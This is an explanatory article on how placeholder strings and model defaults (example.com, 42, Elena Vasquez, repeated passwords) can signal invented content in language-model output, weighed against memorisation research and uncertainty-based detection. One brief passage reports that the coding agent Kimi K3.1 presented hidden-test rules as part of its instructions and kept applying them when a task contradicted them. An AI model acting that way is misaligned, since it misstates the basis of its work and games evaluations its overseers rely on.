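# Placeholder values and stock examples as signs of invented content in AI output

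## What counts as a stock value, and how to judge it as evidence

A stock value is a string commonly used as filler, such as the web address example.com, the name John Smith or the number 42. Language models sometimes write a stock value where a real fact belongs. A server log may then contain an address that no public server can have, or a staff page may name an expert who doesn't exist. Some reviewers and security analysts treat stock values as a sign that a text, citation or dataset contains invented material. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models invent material without using stock values, and how often people use stock values honestly.

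### What a language model does when it lacks a fact

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to estimate what comes next. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it follows instructions and answers questions. If a prompt asks for a date, some date is a likely continuation, whether or not the training text contained the right one. Neither stage builds a table of facts where the model could look up the date and find it missing.

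Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. They argue mathematically that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Post-training then does little to discourage guessing, because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

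Of those three dates, only 1 January looks like filler, while the other two look like ordinary birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong but plausible for a computer scientist. A few anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can invent a fact without using a stock value.

### Confabulation, ordinary error and copying

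Confabulation, or invented content, is content that a model presents as fact with no basis in its input, in a record or in what it has learned. Researchers more often say "hallucination", a word they apply to almost any mistake. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the information-literacy writer Mike Caulfield's complaint that a term for "stuff made up out of nothing" now covers every imperfect summary.

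*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts false statements more usefully, by their likely origin. The researchers collected false statements from 14 models and searched large training collections for their source. Some were ordinary errors, where the correct fact was in the training text but the model still got it wrong, as with the colleges that US senators had attended. Others repeated falsehoods found in the training text. For example, many of the non-existent software packages that models recommended appeared there under exactly the same names. The researchers use the term "fabrication" only when neither the correct fact nor the falsehood was present, and this category is the closest to confabulation.

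A model can copy details from its prompt as well as from its training data. In December 2024 Google's AI summary gave a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film sequel that did not exist. The model had faithfully summarised a fan wiki for imagined sequels. Willison accepted the objection that this was not a classic hallucination, though he still counted it as a bug in Google's system. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for training data, classing a false answer that agrees with what the model learned as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. Similarly, if a web page lists example.com as its contact address and a model repeats it, the model has not invented that value.

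The definitions of these errors are not settled. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" only for a confident error that persists under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on which source is treated as true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The answer contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world.

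### Three kinds of stock value

Reserved placeholders are values that a standard or a vendor's documentation sets aside for use in examples. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists example.com, example.net and example.org, along with all names ending in .test, .example, .invalid or .localhost. The aim was to keep writers from picking a name at random for a manual and later finding that somebody had registered it. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) sets aside three blocks of 256 internet addresses each, beginning 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. No one may hold these addresses, and the document advises network operators to filter them out. Companies also create their own placeholders. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, prints the access key AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE in its manuals, with a matching secret that ends in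 EXAMPLEKEY. Its instructions for setting up a credentials file tell readers to replace both with their own values.

Textbook examples are stock values only by custom. They include John Smith and the string ' OR '1'='1, which many tutorials use to show how an attacker tricks a database into accepting a false login. No authority keeps these values out of real use, so they can become real data. Enriquez Olguin and McNeil, engineers at the network-equipment maker Cisco, write that the company's sample configurations used the address 1.1.1.1 for years. That address now belongs to a public server that translates web names into numeric addresses. Arkko and colleagues mention a large block of addresses beginning 128.66 that appeared in old examples although nobody had ever reserved it, and that a registry may assign like any other.

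Model defaults are names, numbers or phrases that a model produces far more often than chance when the prompt leaves the choice open. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in about half the calls.

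Much of this bias comes from post-training. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions, calculating the exact probability each model assigned to each number to avoid the noise of repeated sampling. All 15 spread their probability less evenly after tuning. The change was clearest in Google's small model gemma-3-4b. When choosing a number between 1 and 30, it spread its probability fairly evenly before tuning but put practically all of it on 17 afterwards. Jang and colleagues followed the model OLMo-2 through three stages of post-training and found that its choices strayed further from the requested odds at every stage.

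Names follow a similar pattern. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to make up experts. One version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. OpenAI's models favoured Elara Voss, but less strongly. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 prompts per model and type of request, but 93% is too high to be a sampling accident.

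All of these experiments measure what a model does when nothing favours one answer over another. A model that lacks a fact is in a similar position, so we can reasonably expect it to give the same default answers, though this is an inference. A question about a real person's birthday contains clues (a country, a profession, a period) that a request for a random number does not, and those clues can move the guess away from the default.

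### Machine-written, invented, or the work of one model

A reader who finds a stock value may conclude that a machine wrote the text, that its content is invented, or that a particular model wrote it. People often confuse these conclusions, but each needs its own evidence.

Claude models often used the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as a pair. Brzozowski and Chung found the two as protagonists of novels and stories on Amazon and Medium. A machine probably wrote those texts or helped to, but they are not confabulation, because fiction does not present its characters as fact. The pair were also falsely presented as the volcano experts of a website about volcanoes. People invent stock values without a machine too, as when someone enters John Smith and an example.com address in a registration form. Brzozowski and Chung also point out that there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus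 Chen. They based each verdict on a search as well as the name, and found nobody of that name in the stated field and at the stated institution.

Numbers are a weak sign even of machine authorship, at least over short ranges. Ansari cites an older collection of surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. A table full of sevens might therefore come from a chatbot or from a person making up entries.

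Identifying the particular model is harder still. Favourite names differ by company and even by version, which helps, but models from different companies also share defaults. In Ansari's tests, 7 was the favourite between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 set-ups, so it hardly separates one model from another. Favourites varied more over longer ranges, where no number led in more than 42% of set-ups. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar overlap in prose. It compared 25 models on open-ended questions and examined the 50 most similar answers to each question. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would have come from one if each model had its own style. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, though some remained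 after allowing for that. A shared phrase is therefore poor evidence for one model, but how poor is still disputed.

### The same value in different places

A stock value means different things in different documents. A reserved address is good practice in a manual and normal in a test system. The network company Cloudflare, for example, uses 192.0.2.1 in its instructions to stand for a blog's server, as the standard intends. The same address is suspect in the log of a live public server, which records where each visitor came from, because nobody holds that address and networks should be discarding its traffic.

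A reserved address in a log is suspect but not impossible, since a sender can forge the address a message appears to come from. Live networks also use these values legitimately. NSRC's *RTBH within an AS Lab*, a training exercise for network operators, has trainees set every router to discard anything bound for 192.0.2.1. When an attack begins, the operator can announce that traffic to the chosen destination should go by way of 192.0.2.1, and all the routers drop it at once. That address in a router's configuration can therefore be a sign of competent work. Eastlake and Panitz warned in 1999 that test software escapes into live use and that examples meant only for documentation end up in released code, so a log showing that a program tried to reach example.com may accurately record a programmer's mistake.

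### Weighing a stock value with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns these considerations into arithmetic. It needs the share of records that are invented before anyone looks for stock values, and two rates. Coverage is the share of invented records that carry a stock value (statisticians call it recall). The false alarm rate is the share of genuine records that carry one. The result is the precision, the share of flagged records that really are invented:

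precision = (coverage × share invented) ÷ (coverage × share invented + false alarm rate × share genuine)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are invented, and that a stock value appears in 20% of the invented records and 1% of the genuine ones. A search for stock values then flags 10 of the invented records and misses the other 40. It also flags 1% of the 950 genuine records, or 9.5 on average. Precision is 10 ÷ 19.5, about 51%, so about half of the flagged records are invented.

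The table keeps coverage at 20% and changes the other two quantities. All the figures are illustrative and come from no measurement.

| Invented records in 1,000 | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Inventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 51% | 40 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 95 | 9.5% | 40 |
| 500 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 95% | 400 |

Coverage divided by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a stock value favours "invented" over "genuine". The ratio is 20 in the first and third rows. In the second row, a tenfold rise in false alarms cuts it to 2, which makes the stock value a poor sign of invention. Multiplying the starting odds of invention by the ratio gives the new odds, so in the first row 1 to 19 becomes 20 to 19. The same sign works well in the third row because half the records are invented to begin with.

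Where a value appears affects its false alarm rate, which is how often it occurs in genuine content. If 95% of the genuine sample addresses in manuals are reserved ones, the likelihood ratio there is at most about 1.05, so a reserved address is practically worthless as a sign of invention. The ratio also depends on the conclusion being tested. Testing whether a text is machine-written requires comparing machine texts with human texts, while testing whether a record is invented requires comparing false records with true ones. A name such as Elena Vasquez may have a high ratio in the first test and a low ratio in the second.

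The absence of a stock value is only weak evidence that a record is genuine. In the first row, the search leaves 980.5 records unflagged on average, and 40 of them are invented. So 4.1% of the unflagged records are invented, compared with 5% of all records before the search.

### Where the three views part

One view is that a good list of stock values can catch invented content because of memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce specific strings from its training data. Strings that appeared often in that data should be the ones the model produces when it has nothing better. Other researchers look for uncertainty instead, for instance through semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it gets the same question repeatedly. A third view is that neither sign is enough and that only a grounding check against an outside record can settle whether a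 value was invented. This check tests whether the value appears in, or follows from, its claimed source.

Supporters and critics of lists disagree about how much a list can catch, since it finds only inventions that look like filler, and an invented date like 15 June doesn't. They also disagree about how often genuine content contains the same values. That varies so much between a manual and a server log that no single false alarm rate works for both. Supporters must also show that a default name or phrase is a sign of false content and not just of chatbot use, a distinction that matters more as honest writers start using chatbots. Finally, the two sides disagree about how long any sign remains useful. In tests by Brzozowski and Chung, the name Elena Vasquez went to about two thirds of one Claude model's invented experts in May 2025, but to a tenth of those from the much newer Claude Opus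 4.7.

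## The view that a list of stock values can catch invention

The argument for lists is based on how language models learn. When a model lacks a fact, training may push it towards whatever most often filled similar gaps in its training text. If so, its inventions should repeat, and anyone who collects the repeated strings can search for them.

### Why the commonest filler comes first

In pretraining, the model pays a penalty at every position: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose the training text contains thousands of pages with a contact address, and the model can't work out from the rest of a page which address belongs there. It must then use the same probabilities for all of them. If q is the share of these pages that carry a given address, and p is the probability the model gives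 to that address, then

average penalty = −Σ (q × log p)

with the sum running over all the addresses. The penalty is lowest when p equals q for every address. So if 30% of the pages carry example.com and 70 real addresses have 1% each, the best the model can do is give example.com a probability of 30% and each of the others 1%. The filler is then 30 times as likely as any single rival.

Developers can widen this lead by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.7, the 30% in this example becomes about 65%, and at 0 the model picks example.com every time.

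The same arithmetic explains why a list misses most invented birthdays. No date dominates among real ones, so a model's guesses should scatter widely.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models fall back on a shared default. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, by training it further on a modest set of multiple-choice questions. They judged how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the original model did on it. In one version of the training set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar new questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers shifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and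 half C.

The researchers call this default a "blind guess", meaning the single set of probabilities that gives the lowest total penalty if used for every unfamiliar training example. They could also make the default harmless by labelling the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. This link disappeared when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

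This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed the default by changing only the examples. But the defaults they studied were letters and a refusal, so extending the finding to names and web addresses requires a further inference.

### What happens inside the model

Some of the fallback is visible in the model's internal numbers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual units that push a model's predictions towards or away from the plain frequency of each token in ordinary text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this behaviour to a simpler structure. Just before it predicts a token, a model holds a long list of numbers that it converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. One direction in the space of those numbers encodes token frequency. The prediction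 then splits into two factors:

probability of a token ∝ (its frequency in the training text)^λ × support from the context

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on token frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another, it starts with a 100 to 1 advantage when λ is 1, a 10 to 1 advantage when λ is 0.5 and no advantage when λ is 0. A negative λ favours the rarer token.

Liu and colleagues gave a model a series of prompts that ended with "we can find the". λ was low when the prompt had a precise opening, such as "In the Louvre", and rose as the opening became vaguer, up to "In this world". They then tracked λ through 200 Wikipedia passages. It fell as the text provided more information, stayed high when they shuffled the words, and jumped when they spliced in a passage on another subject. So the fallback depends on how informative the context is rather than on its length.

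This supports the list view only in part. The most common tokens in English text are commas, full stops and articles, so frequency alone will never produce "John Smith". The context first has to narrow the choice to surnames, and frequency can then make "Smith" more likely. That second step is a reasonable inference, but the experiments did not test whole fillers. Larger models also tended to have a lower λ. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ fell below zero once there was plenty of context, meaning that the model was suppressing common tokens.

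A model can also output a common token instead of the right answer even when it has learned that answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally describes this as a competition between a candidate that the prompt supports and one that acts as a shortcut because it occurred more often with that kind of task in the training text.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how much frequency matters in such cases. They put 500 factual questions to each of eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could read the start of the correct answer from the model's middle layers, even though the model went on to output a different token. Removing the frequency component changed the output token but rarely to the right one. Strengthening the correct token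 to the level typical of successful answers produced the right first token much more often, although most of the full answers were still wrong. So some errors occur even when the fact is present in the model, and common tokens are not the main obstacle in those cases. The finding is less relevant to facts the model never learned, since there is no right answer to recover.

### How later training narrows the choice

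Post-training sharpens such preferences, as the tests with random numbers showed. Jang and colleagues also measured the effect of each training stage. They asked models to choose among options with stated odds and scored the distance between those odds and the models' choices, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). OLMo-2 scored 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after a final stage that rewards checkable results.

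More training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. When Jang and colleagues gradually added the instruction-tuning changes to the original Qwen2.5, the probability of its most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

One likely cause is human taste. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour the answer with the higher probability under an untuned model, even when both answers are equally correct. In the standard mathematical treatment, preference training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.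 If part of the score is a bonus proportional to the logarithm of the original probability, training raises that probability to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, and after rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1, the 30% for example.com becomes about 93%, even with the temperature unchanged.

Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work that attributes the narrowing to preference training and not to the earlier stage, in which models learn from example answers. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test set drew answers that all meant the same thing. The OLMo-2 scores don't fit that account, because they had already worsened at the earlier stage. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since some models on some datasets vary more than the human material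 they are meant to match, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

Fiction is a harder problem for the simple mechanism, in which a model always picks the most common filler. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts such as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words, among them "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". These words aren't common in the training text, as the simple mechanism would require. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but only 2.7 times per million in contemporary novels, and it was about as rare in web text.

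Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, one of the few models that make this possible. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share grew from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the last stage. This small set of stories, given more weight in the later stages, apparently influenced the model more than all the others. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories, but they did not test this.

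A list built by counting frequent strings on the web will include John Smith and example.com but miss defaults that arose in post-training. Those defaults show up only in large samples of a model's own output, which is how researchers noticed the recurring names of invented experts.

### What memorisation research measured

A list of stock values also works only if models reproduce exact strings, an ability researchers have studied since well before chatbots. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted made-up secrets, which they called canaries, in training text and checked whether a model had memorized them. In one test, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" once to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result.

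To see whether the network had memorised the number, they ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by how likely the network found each of them in that sentence. They then calculated

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)

The planted number ranked first. Because log2(1) is 0, its exposure was log2(1,000,000,000), or about 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. A number ranked 1,000th would score about 19.9 bits, and one in the middle of the ranking would score 1. Exposure therefore measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. The second-ranked number differed from the planted one in only one digit, but the network assigned it a probability about 15 times lower.

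The experiment also showed that a network can memorise a string without producing it unprompted. After "The random number is", the most likely next digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Somebody who let the network write its most likely continuation would not have seen the planted number, so high exposure does not make a string a model default.

Memorisation depended on both how often a canary was repeated and how much other text the model learned from. In a small translation system, one insertion made a canary about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four were enough for complete memorisation. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails, which learned from billions of word sequences. There, a canary needed 10,000 insertions to become about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and a single insertion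 produced no measurable memorisation.

They also checked the method on real secrets by training models on the emails of individual Enron employees, and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they examined.

Carlini and other co-authors later recovered verbatim passages of training text from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They then found that models reproduce more of their training text when a passage occurs in it more often, when the model is larger, and when the prompt includes more of the text before the passage. All three findings fit the list view, since textbook examples and sample credentials occur in thousands of near-identical copies. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the exposure formula, applying it to fine-tuned models because it can detect slight memorisation that never appears in their answers.

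In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They argue that reproducing a string does not prove that a model memorised it. A determined user can get a model to output almost any string, and a model may write out the digits of 2 to the power of 100 because it can calculate them. They instead measured memorisation by how much more compactly they could encode the training data with the model's help. When they trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, storage grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

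Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in a test with random labels. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest of these estimates, it could store only about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. Their own models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, and text compresses well. Still, a model of that size must lose most details that appear only once in its training text and is far more likely to retain strings that appear constantly, an imbalance that the mechanism behind stock values depends on.

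Models can nevertheless retain long, detailed passages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training) on 20 standard benchmarks. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out more questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a question only if its whole text and reference answer matched those in the test.

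On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the test in this way, including one problem's misspelling of "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ERNIE model reproduced 80.1% and the DeepSeek model 0.8%. Exact recall evidently depends on what each developer put into the training data, so a list of strings that one model has memorised may be of little use for another.

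### Irregular's password experiment

Passwords offer an unusually clean test because a good password should never repeat. For *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers at the AI security company Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 separate conversations. They got 30 distinct passwords, one of which, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. Many of the others were similar, and 26 of the 50 in the published list begin with the same eight characters, `G7$kL9#m`.

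No password contained the same character twice, which would be unlikely in 50 random strings. Irregular suggests that the model avoids repeated characters because repeats look less random. Each password looks strong on its own, and a popular strength checker rated one at around 100 bits.

Bits here measure entropy, or unpredictability. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. Irregular assumed an alphabet of 70 characters: 52 letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. If every character is equally likely, each contributes log2(70), or about 6.13 bits, and a password of 16 characters has about 98. When some characters are likelier than others, the entropy of one position is

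entropy = −Σ (p × log2 p)

where p is the probability of each possible character. In the 50 passwords from Claude, the first character was G in 52% of cases and another single character in 18%. With the rarer ones included, that position had about 2.08 bits. Irregular repeated the calculation for every position and added up the results, which came to about 27 bits.

The figure is rough. Adding up positions treats them as independent, but every password in the list that began with G continued with the same seven characters, so the sum counts some uncertainty several times, which raises the estimate. Fifty passwords are also too few to show the rare characters, which lowers it. An average also doesn't show how uneven the output was, since a single guess would have matched 36% of these passwords.

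For GPT-5.2, the researchers could look at the probabilities directly, because OpenAI's interface reports the five most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities. In these passwords, a token was almost always one character. Irregular put everything outside the top five into a sixth group and applied the same formula. At the first position, the letter v had a probability of 46.3% and the sixth group 18.7%, which gave about 2.19 bits. Most later characters had less than 1 bit. The fifteenth was a 2 with a probability of 99.7%. This 20-character password totaled about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random one.

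This second method accounts for how each character depends on those before it, because the model calculates every probability given the earlier characters. But the researchers followed only one password, and another might have contained less predictable characters. Lumping the remaining characters together also lowers the total a little. Still, both methods give totals far below 98 bits. About 20 bits means roughly a million possibilities and 27 bits means about 134 million, whereas 98 bits means a number with 30 digits.

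Raising the temperature did not stop the repetition. Claude generated the 50 passwords at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest that Claude allows, the most common password still appeared twice in 10 attempts, and at 0 it appeared all 10 times. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the lack of variety must come from those probabilities.

In one test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o should have chosen between two options with odds of 70 to 30. It scored them so far apart that only a temperature near 17 would have produced those odds, and OpenAI's limit was 2. A temperature that high would also raise the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the context.

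These results strongly support the list view. A list with one entry would have covered 36% of Claude's passwords, and the chance that a properly random password of that length matches it is about 1 in 3 × 10^29. Few signs have such a high likelihood ratio. However, this result holds for one model and one request. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password, although they reused openings and fragments, so a list for them would need patterns instead of complete strings.

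The default also disappears when the model uses a random generator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually called a standard one when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but made up the password itself when they asked it to "suggest" one. Agents also wrote made-up passwords into configuration files when the user had never mentioned a password. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for two fragments typical of these passwords and found dozens of files containing them. The company proposes using the fragments to identify which model wrote a piece of code, and warns that attackers could use them to guess passwords.

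A match in one of those files is strong evidence that a model chose the password, but it does not show that anything in the file is false. If a developer set up a database with that password, it is the database's real password.

### When repetition points to invention

The main objection to lists is that memorised strings are often true. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. Repetition makes a string easy to reproduce, but it usually also gives the model a chance to learn where the string belongs. The recited HumanEval problems came with their correct solutions. Treating familiar text as a warning sign would mostly flag accurate content, such as famous quotations, standard definitions and the speed of light.

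Supporters of lists can answer that a repeated value suggests invention only where the text needed a fact specific to the case, such as a visitor's address in a log, a patient's date of birth or the author of an obscure article. Repeating a definition is not a sign of invention, because a definition should be the same in every document. Similarly, a model that gives 14 March as Einstein's birthday is repeating a common and correct fact. But if it gives 14 March for each of 30 little-known academics, it has almost certainly invented most of those dates, because on average fewer than one of the 30 would have been born on that day.

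*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a case where a string was correct in one place and wrong in another. In audits, the coding agent Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts at a set of tasks. When auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the agent kept applying it, although it was true of the original test but not of the new instructions. The stock phrases that the speech recogniser Whisper writes during silence are similar. Real speakers say them all the time, so the error is in attributing them to this recording.

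So each entry in a workable list has to pair a string with the kind of position where it is suspicious. This answers the objection, but a reviewer usually can't compile such a list alone. Finding values that repeat across unrelated cases requires many outputs from the same model, and a reviewer usually has a single document. The reviewer must therefore borrow someone else's list, which may be based on a different model or on a version that the developer has since retrained.

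## The view that uncertainty is the better sign

A reviewer without a list of common placeholders may still be able to check an answer by asking the model the same question again. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing. Researchers who prefer this approach measure how unsure the model was, not which words it chose, using either repeated answers or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). This could expose inventions that a list would miss, such as a birthday of 15 June.

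### Why guesses should scatter

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about him gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may spread over many professions, and the one the model picks is likely to be wrong. The stock name is in the prompt, and the invented profession is an ordinary word that a list of stock values would not catch.

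The theory of rewarded guessing explains why the model names a profession at all. Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, which is telling valid statements from false ones. Half of their test statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

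share of false output ≥ 2 × share misclassified − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the middle term is only about 0.005. Pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. A pretrained model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

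The theory links errors to facts that appear only once in the training text, which fits birthdays better than citations. Most publications are mentioned in several places, yet models often invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this happens because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. The theory sets only a minimum error rate, so invented citations don't refute it, but they show that rarity is not the whole explanation.

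Later training could teach a model to decline, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper gave no credit for declining. The 2026 article shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

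When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, but its accuracy rose only to 21.8%. These figures imply that about 43% of its original answers were right, compared with roughly 9% of the extra ones. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which is good evidence that it has a usable signal of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues propose eliciting this signal by stating the penalty for wrong answers in every question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

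### Asking the same question many times

SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's text. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then generated 20 more from each prompt at a temperature of 1. For every sentence in the original passage, they asked a language model whether each of the 20 new passages supported it. A "yes" scored 0 and a "no" scored 1, so an average of 0.9 meant that 18 of the 20 did not support the sentence.

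Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences partly or wholly inaccurate. Scores are precision averaged over every level of coverage. Flagging sentences at random would score 73%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93%. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored between 81% and 88%, depending on the formula. On the harder test of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53%, against 30% for chance.

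One version that needed little compute only looked for a word that was rare or absent in the other samples, and it still scored 86% on the main test. It does the opposite of a list of stock values, because it treats a word the model keeps repeating as safe.

Counting words has an obvious weakness, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. They first sample ten answers to a question. A language model then checks whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and they group the answers for which this holds in both directions. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and calculate

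semantic entropy = −Σ (p × log p)

where p is the probability of a group. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, p is simply the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group.

They tested six models from 2023 on five sets of questions and reported AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

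The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered a question about a broadcaster's launch sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need extra steps. The researchers extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

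This sampling takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to estimate the entropy from the model's activations in one pass. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate it with less compute.

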